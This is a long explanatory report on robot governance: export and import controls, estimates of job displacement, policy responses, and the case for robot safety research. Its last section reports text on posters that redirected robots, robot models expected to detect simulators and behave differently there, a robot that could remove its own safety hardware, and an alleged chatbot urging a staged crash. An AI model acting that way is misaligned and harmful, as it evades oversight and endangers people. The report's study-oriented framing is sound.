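Vermeer and colleagues acknowledge that restrictions would have an economic cost, but they don't estimate it in dollars. They find few if any restrictions that policymakers could adopt without regret, since a capability that makes a robot more useful also makes it more dangerous in the wrong hands. The cost would be highest for humanoids, because buyers value a general-purpose machine for functions beyond those that any single task requires.

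Vermeer and colleagues also expect enforcement to be weak. Governments and companies would first have to agree that a ban was necessary. Malicious builders would ignore it, and legitimate companies might obey its wording while defeating its purpose. Inspectors probably could not keep up with so many robots in use.

Inspection may be less of an obstacle than they fear. If checking one robot takes an hour and an inspector works 1,600 hours a year, 63 inspectors could check a fleet of 100,000 every year. Five million robots would require about 3,100 inspectors, or far fewer if they checked only a random sample. The harder problem is that an owner can change a robot's software or hardware the day after the inspection.

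### Publishing robotics research

Restricting finished robots doesn't stop someone from building one with published software. Biologists have faced a similar problem for longer, and their preprint servers screen papers for dangerous material. Righetti and Boulanin point out that roboticists have nothing comparable. They think closing the field would be very damaging, and they treat openness as a matter of degree.

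A laboratory with a new robot foundation model could release it in stages, which would give the laboratory time to watch for misuse and add safeguards. It could first publish a paper without the most sensitive details, then run the model on its own computers for outside users, then give copies to vetted researchers, and only later release it to everyone. Righetti and Boulanin cite OpenAI's releases from GPT-2 to GPT-4 as an example of staged release. The laboratory could also stop before the final step, which it can't undo, or publish only a less capable version.

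Righetti and Boulanin also suggest that software repositories ask users of high-risk code to prove who they are and state what they want it for, as gene synthesis companies do. These checks work better for gene synthesis, because the company makes and ships a physical product for every order and can therefore check every customer. A roboticist who passes the check once can copy the code for anyone.

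They would sort research into risk levels, modelled on biosafety levels. Low-risk work would need no screening, high-risk work would need extra precautions, and mainstream journals and conferences would reject work classed as unacceptable. Funders could require a risk assessment, and professional bodies could give awards for good ones. The authors admit that laboratories or governments could use such rules as a pretext for secrecy, which could hinder the free pursuit of knowledge. Secrecy could also hinder safety research. Researchers tested most of the safety filters for vision-language-action models on π0.5, which they could use because Physical Intelligence had released it openly.

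Righetti and Boulanin's strictest option is to set red lines. Roboticists would agree on unacceptable uses and prohibit them in software licences, so that a developer could cut off or sue anyone who broke the terms. Licences apply across borders, which national laws usually don't, but Righetti and Boulanin concede that self-regulation may lack a firm legal basis. They expect agreement to come slowly, given how long states have argued over autonomous weapons.

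### The American import listing

In the United States, most electronic devices need authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before anyone can import or sell them. On 28 July 2026 the FCC added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List, which makes new models ineligible for authorisation. *The FCC Covered List* (Badgi, 2026) describes how the list expanded from particular suppliers to entire categories of foreign technology.

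The FCC's public notice (2026) cites dependence on foreign supply chains and the danger that hostile actors could spy through robots or "remotely commandeer" them. National Law Review's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) reports that the officials behind the listing cited an incident in which someone remotely accessed thousands of foreign-made robots in American homes, reportedly as many as 7,000.

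Mondaq's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices To The Covered List* (2026) quotes the official definition of an advanced robotic device. It covers ground robots that work at a distance from a human operator and weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including any docking station. They must also have sensors, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software that controls functions such as navigation. Humanoids, robot dogs, vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers can qualify. The definition excludes fixed industrial arms, medical devices and road vehicles, and drones have their own entry on the list.

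A robot is exempt from the listing if its manufacturer makes it in the United States and more than 65% of the cost of its parts is domestic. The threshold rises to 75% in 2029. A humanoid built in an American factory from $20,000 of parts, of which $13,500 (67.5%) are domestic, passes today but would fail in 2029. The remaining $6,500 could include the foreign computer that receives the robot's updates, so the test measures where the money is spent but is a poor guide to who could take control.

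*FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that under the listing, companies may keep selling models the FCC approved earlier and may update certain software until at least 1 January 2029, but need a separate waiver to change hardware. A company can therefore keep selling a robot with a known weakness but needs a waiver to replace the faulty part. According to an FCC fact sheet (2026), federal agencies may still buy and use the new models.

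Companies can ask the Department of War for an exemption, but they must submit a plan to set up or expand manufacturing in the United States. Steptoe's *FCC Conditional Approvals For Advanced Robots Show A Path Forward For Manufacturers* (2026) reports approvals in September for lawn mowers by the Swedish company Husqvarna and warehouse robots by India's ANSCER. Both approvals last indefinitely if the company keeps to its manufacturing plan and the products pass updated vetting. The vetting may improve security, but the manufacturing condition mainly affects where the robots are made.

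The import ban will also hurt American developers, who rely heavily on Chinese robots to develop their AI, according to Caixin's *U.S. Takes Aim at Chinese Robot-Makers With Sweeping Import Ban* (2026). Researchers may still be able to import unauthorised models under existing exceptions, but the FCC has proposed cutting the limit from 4,000 units to 40. Forty robots would be enough for one laboratory's experiments but too few for the long reliability trials that certification would require.

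### Tariffs on industrial robots

On 28 October 2026, President Trump signed a proclamation finding that imports of robots and industrial machinery threaten national security. Mintz's *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics* (2026) explains that the proclamation imposes no tariffs or quotas yet. Officials must negotiate with trading partners and report by about 26 April 2027, and the president may then act.

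The proclamation covers the factory arms that the FCC left out, as well as cutting tools, stamping presses and industrial ovens. According to Mayer Brown's *President Trump Issues Proclamation On Imports Of Robotics, Industrial Machinery* (2026), the Commerce Department found some cybersecurity risks, along with heavy dependence on imports and too little domestic production. Possible remedies include subsidies or other incentives for investment in American factories. Equipment such as industrial ovens is unlikely to be used as a weapon, so the policy is best understood as protecting manufacturing capacity.

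### China's export licences

From 29 December 2026, Chinese exporters need a licence to sell certain legged robots abroad. Press accounts differ on whether the requirement covers humanoids. A Bloomberg report in The Straits Times described curbs on humanoids and other bipedal machines, while AP reported that finished humanoids seemed broadly exempt.

The official text, reproduced in IT之家's *商务部、海关总署对部分腿式机器人相关物项实施出口管制，12 月 29 日起实施* (2026), supports AP's account. It exempts robots with one or two legs unless someone could assemble them into a controlled robot. Other legged robots require a licence if they reach any one of the thresholds below.

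| Property | Robots with feet | Robots with wheels on their legs |
|---|---|---|
| Weight with battery, at rated load | 80 kg | 80 kg |
| Weight without battery | 65 kg | 65 kg |
| Stable operation in heat or cold | 55°C or above, or −30°C or below | The same |
| Communication | Radio set or satellite | The same |
| Top speed | 20 km/h | 25 km/h |
| Maximum range | 15 km | 25 km |
| Jump length | 60 cm | 100 cm |
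| Climbing height | 30 cm | 80 cm |

The controls also cover powered joints designed for these robots if the joints exceed both 200 newton-metres of torque and 100 newton-metres per kilogram. A 250 newton-metre joint needs a licence if it weighs 2 kg but not if it weighs 3 kg. Exporters whose products come close to a limit must declare the exact figures, and customs can hold the goods while it questions the exporter.

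The rules on software and know-how are broader because they apply to all legged robots, including humanoids. They cover operating systems, simulators, and software for collecting data and training models, as well as technology for robot arms, dexterous hands and coordinating several robots. So a company can export a finished humanoid without a licence but needs one to export the design technology for its hands. It is unclear whether the software already installed in an exempt humanoid needs its own licence.

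The commerce ministry told Global Times (2026) that the controlled items could serve military purposes such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal. The thresholds for range, temperature and satellite links fit that explanation, but a robot dog below all of these thresholds could still be used to stalk someone or carry a small weapon. The broad rules on software and know-how look more like an effort to keep a commercial lead. Reuters' *China imposes export controls on certain robots and related technology* suggests that China may want to exploit its near-monopoly in many robotics supply chains.

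The effect on sales may be modest, since many of Unitree's robot dogs are small research models. The ministry has also promised to approve licence applications that meet the rules. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told AP that some manufacturers might move production abroad to avoid the controls.

### Which restrictions would prevent violence

The table compares the restrictions in two situations, one where an owner arms a robot or uses it to hurt someone, and one where an attacker takes over thousands of household robots. The ratings are judgements, since nobody has measured the restrictions' effects.

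| Restriction | Who enforces it | Owner misuses a robot | Attacker takes over a fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 pledge | Each signatory | The company can withdraw support | Little effect |
| Laws against arming robots | Police and courts | Deter owners whom police can trace | Little effect |
| UN treaty, if states agree on one | Governments | None outside war | None outside war |
| RAND's limits, if a government adopts them | A regulator | Reduce the harm, unless the owner alters the robot | Reduce both the chance and the harm |
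| Publication norms | Laboratories, funders, journals | More work for the attacker | More work for the attacker |
| FCC listing | The FCC | Fewer new models to choose from | Fewer foreign suppliers, but no test of American robots' security |
| US tariffs, if imposed | US customs | Little effect | Little effect |
| China's licences | Chinese customs | Harder to obtain fast or long-range robot dogs | Little effect |

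The FCC listing addresses takeover indirectly. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) describes the listing as neutral between countries on paper but widely understood to target China. Excluding Chinese suppliers would make it harder for the Chinese government to misuse its influence over them, but it would not stop a criminal from exploiting a flaw in an American robot. China's hardware thresholds address foreign armies more than crime, and they do not restrict the Chinese army's own research on armed robots.

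None of these measures would have prevented the incident in Cologne. The robot carried no weapon, it was a small humanoid of the kind that China exempts, and it was in Germany, where the American listing doesn't apply. Europe may receive more such robots, as Su told CNN that many Chinese manufacturers now see it as their main destination.

An importing country could address takeover more directly by barring the sale of any robot, domestic or foreign, whose maker can't show who can sign its updates and how it protects that power. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to this, because its security duties will apply to foreign and European products alike.

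## Estimating how many jobs robots displace

Even a safe, certified and legally imported robot can put someone out of work. Displacement is the loss of human work when a machine takes over tasks people were paid to do. Economists have measured it for industrial robots, mostly programmed arms that weld, paint and move parts. Nobody has measured it for robots that run on foundation models, because factories don't yet use humanoids at scale. Any estimate for these newer robots has to combine the evidence from industrial robots with assumptions about how much the new ones cost and how fast they work.

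### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, model an industry as a range of tasks, of which robots can do a share θ. When robots improve and θ rises slightly, the industry's employment L changes by

d ln L = −dθ/(1 − θ) + (1/α) d ln Y − (σ + 1/α − 1) d ln P

The term −dθ/(1 − θ) is the displacement effect, the work that people lose to robots. The term with Y, the area's total output, is the productivity effect. Robots make production cheaper, so people can buy more, and demand rises for work robots can't do. The term with P, the price of the industry's product, represents the jobs added when that price falls and sales rise. α is the weight of these tasks in production, as opposed to other machinery and buildings, and σ measures how readily customers switch between industries' products.

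Suppose people do 80% of an industry's tasks and robots become able to do another 2%. The displacement effect is a 2.5% loss of jobs (0.02/0.8). With α at 0.67, the value Acemoglu and Restrepo use, output in the area would have to grow by about 1.7% to offset this loss if prices stayed the same. In theory, total employment could rise or fall, so economists have to look at the data.

The equation leaves out tasks that don't exist yet. A factory that buys robots needs people to program and repair them, and over time companies invent products that need new kinds of work. Acemoglu and Restrepo warn that such effects may emerge slowly, so a study covering 15 years could miss some of them.

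### Why one robot costs six jobs locally and three nationally

The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counts robots by country and industry but not by town. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore used the mix of industries in 722 American commuting zones (areas within which most people live and work) to estimate each zone's exposure to robots. Detroit is the most exposed because it makes cars, and carmakers use 38% of the robots.

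A struggling American industry might buy robots and lay off workers for the same reason, which would make robots appear to displace more jobs than they do. To avoid this bias, the study uses the spread of robots in European countries that were ahead of the United States in adopting them. It also finds that the areas exposed to robots had much the same trends as other areas between 1970 and 1990, before most of the robots arrived.

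Between 1990 and 2007, each additional robot per thousand workers in an area lowered the share of people in work there by 0.39 percentage points and hourly wages by 0.77%, compared with other areas. That is about six jobs lost per robot, though MIT News' *How many jobs do robots really replace?* gives 6.6. Many of these jobs were outside factories, because people who lose their wages spend less in local shops and on building work.

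Comparing areas can't show the effect on the whole country. If robots make cars cheaper everywhere, for example, the benefit doesn't show up in the comparison. Acemoglu and Restrepo calculated the national effect with a model, assuming that robots cut costs by 30% and that each does the work of three people in the tasks it takes over. In the model, one more robot per thousand workers lowers wages by 0.42% and employment by about 400,000 jobs, or 3.3 per robot. The often-quoted figure of 3.3 is therefore less certain than the local estimate it comes from, and Acemoglu and Restrepo advise more caution with it.

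These losses were large per robot but small for the country, because it had few robots. Estimated by the same method, growing imports from China lowered local employment about 2.5 times as much. When Acemoglu and Restrepo extended the period to 2014, the local loss fell to about four jobs per robot, while the loss in wages grew. They suggest that some people had found work again at lower pay.

### German factories lost jobs and services gained them

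Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, applied the same method to 402 German regions between 1994 and 2014. The average region gained 4.6 robots per thousand workers, several times the American increase, yet total employment hardly changed. Each robot reduced manufacturing employment by about 1.7 jobs, but regions gained about two jobs per robot outside manufacturing, mostly in firms that sell services such as cleaning, security and computing to other businesses.

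The offset is uncertain. With standard errors designed for this kind of exposure measure, the 95% confidence interval for total employment runs from about two jobs lost per robot to two and a half gained. The German results rule out a local loss as large as the American one, but not a moderate loss.

Dauth and colleagues also followed individual workers. Those already in exposed factories became more likely to stay with their employer, often in a better job at the same plant. Workers who had to leave their plant lost a lot of income. Most of the missing factory jobs were ones that young people would otherwise have started in. More young people in these regions went to university instead of vocational training, so some may have ended up better off.

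Several differences could explain why Germany did better. Dismissing workers is expensive there, so employers have a reason to find them new tasks. Displacement was also concentrated in regions with weaker unions. Robots did not trigger mass layoffs, so shops and builders kept their customers. Germany also exports many cars, and its carmakers could sell more abroad when robots lowered their costs. Robots in the car industry account for most of the growth in service jobs. Countries can't all repeat this, because one country's extra exports partly replace sales by others.

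### Studies of industries and firms

*Robots at Work* (Graetz and Michaels, 2018) compared industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. Robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, or roughly 5% over the period. Total employment did not fall significantly, but low-skilled workers' share of it did. In a summary on Robohub, the economists add that each further robot seemed to bring smaller gains.

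The most recent study, *Robots and Workers* (Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen, 2025), covers Dutch firms and their employees from 2009 to 2020. Firms that adopted robots employed about 4% more people than similar firms, but employment fell at their competitors. Surveys of companies that use robots can therefore mislead, because they miss the losses elsewhere. If a firm with 1,000 workers bought robots and hired 40 more people, while ten rivals of the same size each cut 10 jobs, such a survey would count 40 new jobs even though the industry had lost 60 overall.

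Workers in routine blue-collar jobs earned about 5.4% less after their firm adopted robots, while colleagues whose tasks robots couldn't do earned 3.4% more. Part of this gap existed beforehand, since the firms that later bought robots already employed people with higher earning potential in the jobs robots couldn't do. Comparing each worker with their own past earnings reduces the figures to a 1% loss and a 1.5% gain. The study counts any firm that had imported more than about €2,500 worth of robots as an adopter. This threshold is low, but others gave very similar results.

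| Study | What it compares | Jobs | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Restrepo | 722 US areas, 1990–2007 | About 6 lost per robot locally, 3.3 nationally | Lower, mostly for low and middle earners |
| Dauth and colleagues | 402 German regions, 1994–2014 | 1.7 lost per robot in manufacturing, 2.0 gained elsewhere | Little change on average |
| Graetz and Michaels | Industries in 17 countries, 1993–2007 | No significant fall in total, fewer hours for the low-skilled | Higher on average |
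| Acemoglu and colleagues | Dutch firms and workers, 2009–2020 | More at adopters, fewer at competitors | Lower for routine workers, higher for others |

The studies' estimates of the effect on total employment differ partly because some compare industries and others compare areas. If a shop near a car plant closes, a comparison of areas includes the lost jobs, but a comparison of industries can miss them. The findings on who loses are much more consistent. In all four studies, robots hurt the people whose tasks they took over, or people who would have been hired for those tasks, and most of the gains went to others.

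### Why the old figures may not fit the new robots

Multiplying 100,000 humanoids by 3.3 jobs per robot gives 330,000 lost jobs, but this estimate is of little use because the 3.3 comes from fast, specialised arms in car and electronics factories. A humanoid that works at half human speed replaces much less labour than one of those arms.

Some differences point to larger effects, however. Robot integrators, the specialists who install and program industrial robots, account for two-thirds to three-quarters of the total cost, and Acemoglu and Restrepo infer that the limited supply of integrators held back the gains from robots. A general-purpose robot that takes spoken instructions would need less of this work, so small firms that could never justify an integrator's bill might buy one.

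The new robots could also compete for the cleaning and security jobs that absorbed people in Germany, because developers want to sell humanoids and robot dogs for that work. If the developers succeed, a young person who can't find a factory job may not find work as a cleaner either, and the German experience would be a poor guide to how many jobs the new robots displace.

### What an hour of robot work costs

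An employer will replace a person only if the robot does the same work for less, so cost per hour is a better starting point than old ratios. Suppose a robot costs $30,000, lasts three years, needs $5,000 of upkeep a year and works 4,000 hours a year. These figures are illustrative, and no humanoid has yet been shown to do useful work on these terms. The robot would cost $15,000 a year including upkeep, or $3.75 an hour. If it works at half human speed, the work a person does in an hour would cost $7.50.

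Someone also has to watch the robots and help when they get stuck. A supervisor who costs $30 an hour and looks after five robots adds $6 to each robot-hour, or $12 per human-equivalent hour. The total is $19.50. In general,

cost = (P/N + U) / (H × s) + w / (n × s)

where P is the price, N the life in years, U the yearly upkeep, H the hours worked in a year, s the speed relative to a person, w the supervisor's hourly cost and n the number of robots per supervisor. The table changes one or two of these at a time.

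| Case | Machine | Supervision | Total per human-equivalent hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | $7.50 | $12.00 | $19.50 |
| Full human speed | $3.75 | $6.00 | $9.75 |
| 20 robots per supervisor | $7.50 | $3.00 | $10.50 |
| Full speed and 20 robots per supervisor | $3.75 | $1.50 | $5.25 |
| One robot per supervisor | $7.50 | $60.00 | $67.50 |
| Robot free of charge, same upkeep | $2.50 | $12.00 | $14.50 |
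| Installation costs another $60,000 | $17.50 | $12.00 | $29.50 |

Supervision and speed matter more than the price of the robot, which gets most of the attention. On these assumptions, even a free robot would cost $14.50 an hour. A robot that needs a full-time operator is far too expensive unless the operator's wage is very low, for instance because they work remotely from a poorer country. The installation case resembles what has happened with industrial robots. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a 2013 estimate that a robot's total cost, including installation, programming and integration, can reach $50,000 to $100,000.

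Failures raise the cost. If the robot fails at a share f of its tasks without breaking anything, and a worker who costs $30 an hour does them instead, the total cost in dollars is 19.50 + 30f. The robot saves nothing once f reaches 35%. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 failed at 20–40% of unfamiliar tasks, which would put the cost between $25.50 and $31.50, close to break-even. On familiar tasks, it often failed less than 10% of the time. This suggests that employers will first use such robots for a few repeated jobs and leave varied work to people for longer. This estimate also leaves out broken goods and injuries, which could easily cost more than the labour saved.

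### From 100,000 robots to 100 million

A robot that works 4,000 hours a year at half a person's speed does 2,000 hours' worth of human work, about one full-time job. So 100,000 such robots, roughly the number China expects to build in 2026, could do the work of about 100,000 people if employers found suitable work for all the robots.

The robots would displace fewer than 100,000 people, however, because they need human supervisors. With one supervisor for every five robots, the fleet needs 80 million hours of supervision a year, or 40,000 full-time jobs. The net loss is 60,000 jobs, not counting the jobs that cheaper goods and new tasks create. If one person could supervise 20 robots, the fleet would need only 10,000 supervisors and the net loss would rise to 90,000. Better autonomy therefore displaces more people even if the number of robots stays the same.

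If yearly production doubled ten times, it would reach

100,000 × 2¹⁰ = 102.4 million robots a year

or slightly more than the number of cars, vans, lorries and buses the world now makes. With a three-year life, the robots from the last three years would still be working, about 179 million of them. They could do the work of about 5% of the people employed worldwide today. At five robots per supervisor they would need 72 million supervisors, so growth on this scale makes sense only if robots need much less help.

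Electricity would probably not stop this growth. A robot that draws 500 watts uses 2,000 kilowatt-hours a year, so 179 million of them would use about 360 terawatt-hours, a little over 1% of the electricity the world generates, plus whatever their models use in data centres. Ordinary materials would not stop it either, since a humanoid weighs far less than a car. Specialised parts are more of a problem, because at 30 powered joints per robot, manufacturers would need about three billion joints a year, each with its own motor and usually a gearbox. The factories to make that many don't exist, and the countries that make the parts can restrict exports, as China has begun to do with some of them.

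Reliability affects growth as well as cost. If the robots lasted one year instead of three, the fleet would be only 102 million, and once growth stopped, most production would go into replacing broken machines.

Demand may be the hardest limit to predict. At $30,000 each, 102.4 million robots cost about $3 trillion a year, and buyers have to expect at least that much value from them. Mass production would lower the price of robots, but competition from robots might also lower wages. If workers who compete with robots accepted $19 an hour instead of $30, the robot that costs $19.50 an hour would no longer save money. More people would then keep their jobs, but at lower pay.

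### Robots that build robots

Some forecasters expect growth to speed up once robots can build robots. Alt and colleagues describe the extreme case, an "industrial explosion" in which robots build and maintain other robots, including copies of themselves. They don't estimate how likely this is or when it might happen. Perlo and colleagues say that robots with artificial general intelligence could automate all physical labour.

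A rough calculation suggests that a fleet of robots that did all of its own production work could double in about a year, if it also had the factories and materials. Suppose two-thirds of the robot's $30,000 price eventually pays for labour in the assembly plant, at the parts makers and in the mines. At $30 an hour, that $20,000 buys about 670 hours, which a robot that does 2,000 hours' worth of work a year could supply in four months. At $8 an hour, closer to what some suppliers' workers earn, it buys 2,500 hours, which would take the robot 15 months.

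Sceptics reply that having robots do all the labour is a very demanding condition. If robots do 90% of it and the human workforce stays the same size, production can rise at most tenfold, or a little over three doublings, because people still have to do the remaining tenth. For ten doublings with the same workforce, robots would have to do about 99.9% of the labour. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, too, an industry needs its tasks in fixed proportions, so adding robots for one task doesn't raise output unless somebody also does more of the others.

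The workforce could grow. Building 102.4 million robots without robot labour would take about 34 million people at 670 hours per robot, or 128 million at 2,500 hours. A large country could perhaps recruit 34 million if it made this a priority. So the ten doublings don't strictly require robots to build robots, though growth far beyond that would.

Robot use has historically taken much longer than a year to double. According to Dauth and colleagues, the stock of industrial robots in North America, Europe and Asia rose fivefold between 1993 and 2015, doubling about every nine and a half years. The Netherlands, one of the faster cases, went from 68 robots per 10,000 industrial workers in 2014 to 209 in 2020, a doubling in just under four years. Daron Acemoglu told MIT News that his results would not support the view that robots will take all our jobs, though he called automation a real force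 to be grappled with.

Humanoid production is growing faster than that for now, but new products often grow quickly from a tiny base, and many of the buyers are still researchers and other robot makers. A better test will be whether the same factories and warehouses buy more after their first robots wear out. Ten yearly doublings look unlikely on present evidence, mainly because robots still need so much help. Acemoglu and Restrepo also warn that wages and employment may respond differently once robots become widespread, so slow growth in the past doesn't guarantee mild effects later.

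### Who would own the robots

Displacement takes income from workers, and the owners of robots may receive much of it. When Dutch firms adopted robots, the share of their value added that went to workers fell by about five percentage points. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model of the American economy, capital income rises by 1.87% and wages fall by 0.42%.

In the starting case above, a robot saves $21,000 a year, or $10.50 for each hour of work that would otherwise cost $30. If many companies rent out robots, competition will push the rent down towards cost and customers will keep most of the saving. If only two or three do, they can charge nearly as much as a worker would cost and keep most of the saving themselves. Alt and colleagues expect few owners, because a fleet needs factories, repair centres and access to suppliers as well as computing power. They fear that people would be left with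 insecure physical work that the machines can't do yet.

Perlo and colleagues add that rich people could buy fleets of robots while others would have to rent, which would widen inequality within and between countries. They also expect employers who rely less on workers to respond less to what workers want. A warehouse strike is less effective if robots can keep most orders moving.

Nobody knows yet how concentrated the robot business will be. Chinese firms ship nearly all humanoids, but many of them compete, and a customer can already buy one for about €5,000. Software may become more concentrated than hardware, because a model trained on data from a large fleet will probably work better and attract more customers. Regulators could watch for this by checking whether owners can run another company's model on the same robot.

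### Where there are too few workers

A robot does not displace a worker if it fills a job that nobody wants. Robots have spread fastest in ageing countries, and Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute Europe's lead over the United States in robot adoption largely to its older population. Perlo and colleagues see a case for robots in farming and manufacturing as working-age populations decline, and Alt and colleagues point out that elderly and disabled people could live more independently with physical help from robots.

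Suppose a country's workforce of 50 million shrinks by 0.5% a year, a loss of 250,000 people. In the starting case, each robot does the work of 0.6 full-time workers after subtracting the time people spend supervising it, so the country would have to add about 420,000 robots a year to replace the lost workers. That is more than four times China's expected output for 2026. Robots alone are unlikely to solve an ageing country's labour shortage for many years, and immigration or later retirement would help sooner.

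Employers also complain of shortages when they offer too little pay. A care home that can't find staff at $16 an hour might find them at $22, but once a robot can do part of the job for $19.50 an hour, the home has little reason to raise wages. The robot then holds down the pay of the remaining carers without displacing anyone. Before subsidising robots to fill a shortage, a government should check whether wages in that occupation have been rising, as they normally do when workers are truly scarce.

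### What each policy response would do

Most of the proposals below predate humanoid robots, and they help different people. To compare them, suppose that 100,000 robots do the work of 100,000 people who each cost their employers $30 an hour, and that 60,000 of those people can't find work as supervisors.

A 10% tax on a $30,000 robot adds $3,000, which over the robot's life raises its cost per human-equivalent hour from $19.50 to $20. Employers would buy almost as many robots. The tax would have to be $63,000, more than twice the robot's price, to make the robot as expensive as the worker. That would save the jobs but give up the cheaper goods, and companies could still buy products made by robots abroad. Officials would also have to define a robot, and conveyor belts and software can displace people too. In 2017 South Korea reduced a tax break for companies that invest in automation. Cutting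 a subsidy is easier to defend than imposing a special tax, because it only stops the government from paying companies to replace people.

**Wage insurance.** Someone who loses a job at $30 an hour and finds one at $20 loses $20,000 a year. Insurance could cover half of that loss for two years, which would cost $20,000 per person. The United States has paid a form of it to older workers who lost their jobs to imports. Covering all 60,000 people would cost $1.2 billion, or $12,000 per robot. A robot tax could fund this by raising a robot's cost from $19.50 to $21.50 an hour, and the employer would still save $8.50 an hour. But the insurance wouldn't help someone who never finds a new job, or a school leaver with no previous wage to insure, and young people bore most of the displacement in Germany.

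**Retraining.** The German workers who did well mostly learned new tasks at their own plant, where a job was waiting for them. Training is much less useful without a job at the end of it. People who train to supervise robots could be displaced again within a few years, because the number of supervisors would fall from 40,000 to 10,000 if each could manage 20 robots instead of five. Paying part of an employer's cost of moving staff to other tasks would follow the German pattern more closely than sending workers on courses after they are dismissed.

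Unions can negotiate how fast a company introduces robots and what happens to the staff. If 4% of employees leave or retire each year and the company doesn't replace them, it can cut its workforce by a fifth in about five and a half years without dismissing anyone. Dockworkers on the American east coast went on strike in October 2024 partly over automation, and their 2025 contract keeps a ban on fully automated terminals. In Germany, displacement was weaker in regions with stronger unions, although those regions may differ in other ways. These agreements protect people who already have the jobs, but cuts made by not replacing leavers leave fewer openings for young people who would have applied.

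**Shared ownership.** Citizens or employees could own part of the fleet and receive part of its profits. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend since 1982 from a fund built on oil revenue. If 100,000 robots each earned their owners the full $21,000 a year, a public fund with a fifth of the shares would receive $420 million, or slightly more than a dollar per person in a country of 340 million. With 100 million robots, it would receive about $1,200 per person, if competition and lower wages had not reduced the profit per robot by then. Both amounts are far too small to replace a salary. But unlike wage insurance, the dividend would go to school leavers and people who never find another job, and it would grow with the number of robots.

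A fund would have to buy shares years before they paid much, and it might pick companies that fail. Waiting is also risky, because shares in a robot company will cost more once everybody knows it has succeeded. A government could avoid picking winners by buying a small stake in every listed company, which would also capture gains at firms that use robots but don't make them.

MIT Sloan quotes one of the economists behind the American study as saying that automation generally doesn't bring shared prosperity unless it comes with other technologies that create jobs. Governments can influence this through the research they fund. A robot that helps a carer lift a patient leaves the carer employed and may prevent a back injury, whereas one that does the whole night shift leaves the carer looking for other work. Where carers are not scarce, public money could favour the first design.

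## Deciding whether robots need safety research of their own

Funders who want to make robots safer could support groups that study chatbots, university robotics departments, or new organisations that work only on robots run by foundation models. Researchers choosing a field have similar options. The two fullest arguments for a separate field come from people who are founding such organisations and need donors. Their arguments may still be right, but funders should check them against independent evidence.

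### The case for a separate field

Bear Häon and Kaylene Stocking, who led the steering experiments on VLAs, argue in *The Case for Physical AI Safety* (Physical AI Safety Institute, 2026) that safety research for robots is important, neglected and tractable.

Häon and Stocking think safety research for robots is important because an AI system without a body usually has to persuade a person to act for it if it pursues something harmful in the physical world. They cite an unresolved lawsuit alleging that Google's Gemini told a man to stage a "catastrophic accident" that would destroy a truck at a storage unit at Miami's airport. He gave up waiting for the truck and went home. They say a robot would have removed the need to rely on a person. But the truck hadn't come, so a robot would also have had nothing to attack unless it waited longer.

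The claim that robot safety research is neglected is based mainly on funding. The Physical AI Safety Institute counts $18.7 billion raised by companies that develop robot foundation models or humanoids, and says dedicated funding for their safety "rounds to zero". The total includes $1.23 billion for World Labs, although robotics is only one of several uses for that company's technology. Häon's call for papers (2026) says almost nobody is working on the problem. That is too strong, since the same announcement lists Google DeepMind's head of robot safety and alignment as a speaker. Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *NeurIPS 2025 Workshop on Embodied and Safe-Assured Robotic Systems*, announced a meeting on the subject before either new organisation existed, and the programme of RSS (2026), a leading robotics conference, included a workshop on what "safe" means for generalist robots.

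It is still fair to call the problem neglected relative to the companies' funding. Employing 100 people to work on it full time at $300,000 each would cost $30 million a year, or 0.16% of the money the companies have raised over several years.

To show that the work is tractable, Häon and Stocking point to methods that researchers have already adapted to robots: steering a model from the inside, extending control theory to learned models, and testing models against written constitutions. Their claim that chatbot safety doesn't transfer can still hold if researchers can reuse the methods but not the results. With steering, for example, a researcher has to repeat the search in each new model.

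Alt and colleagues agree with Häon and Stocking and cite them, so a funder shouldn't count the two as independent opinions. They add that robots take in more than language, which opens new ways to manipulate them. In trials with physical robots, researchers changed a robot's behaviour with text on posters and bags, and the attack worked in different lighting and from different angles. Alt and colleagues also expect advanced robot models to notice when they are in a simulator and behave differently there. A robot that can use tools could also, in principle, remove its own safety hardware.

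A third group of researchers argues that robots need their own safety research because software safeguards carry over to them only approximately. A software developer can make an AI agent wait for approval, try an action on a copy of the system, and undo it afterwards. With a robot, a supervisor can't pause a falling load while deciding what to do, a simulator leaves things out, and the log records what the robot perceived, which may be wrong. These researchers place the risk from robots between everyday harms and global catastrophes, because each failure is local but robots with the same model can fail together. The contrast with software is partly one of degree, since a test copy of a computer system can also leave out what its users will do.

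### What the new organisations plan to do

The Physical AI Safety Institute is a non-profit with a seed grant from BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety work. It will offer 12-week fellowships with a stipend, a mentor, computing power and access to physical robots. Few academic groups have both the robots and the necessary simulators and computers. The institute doesn't plan to run a laboratory, but it aims to hold two workshops a year at robotics conferences and to launch a free online course in 2027. Häon scheduled the first workshop for 12 November 2026 in Austin, Texas, and invited negative results as well as successes.

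Some of the workshops will hold competitions. The organisers plan to publish two or three problems 8 to 12 weeks beforehand, each with a baseline and a way of scoring entries, and then to run the finalists' methods on physical robots. In one example, entrants look for the smallest change to a picture or instruction that makes a simulated robot collide with something, use too much force or misread its task.

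Alt and colleagues are founding Convergent Robotics, which will do its own research. Its staff plan to attack leading robot models on physical hardware, in scenarios based on particular threats, and to take the results directly to the companies that make the models. They want to avoid simulators from the start because they expect the models to recognise simulators. In *Threat Models & Mitigations from Physical AGI*, a talk summary, Alt lists five such threats, including bioweapons development and emotional manipulation by robots, and says that a lack of empirical evidence is the main obstacle to progress.

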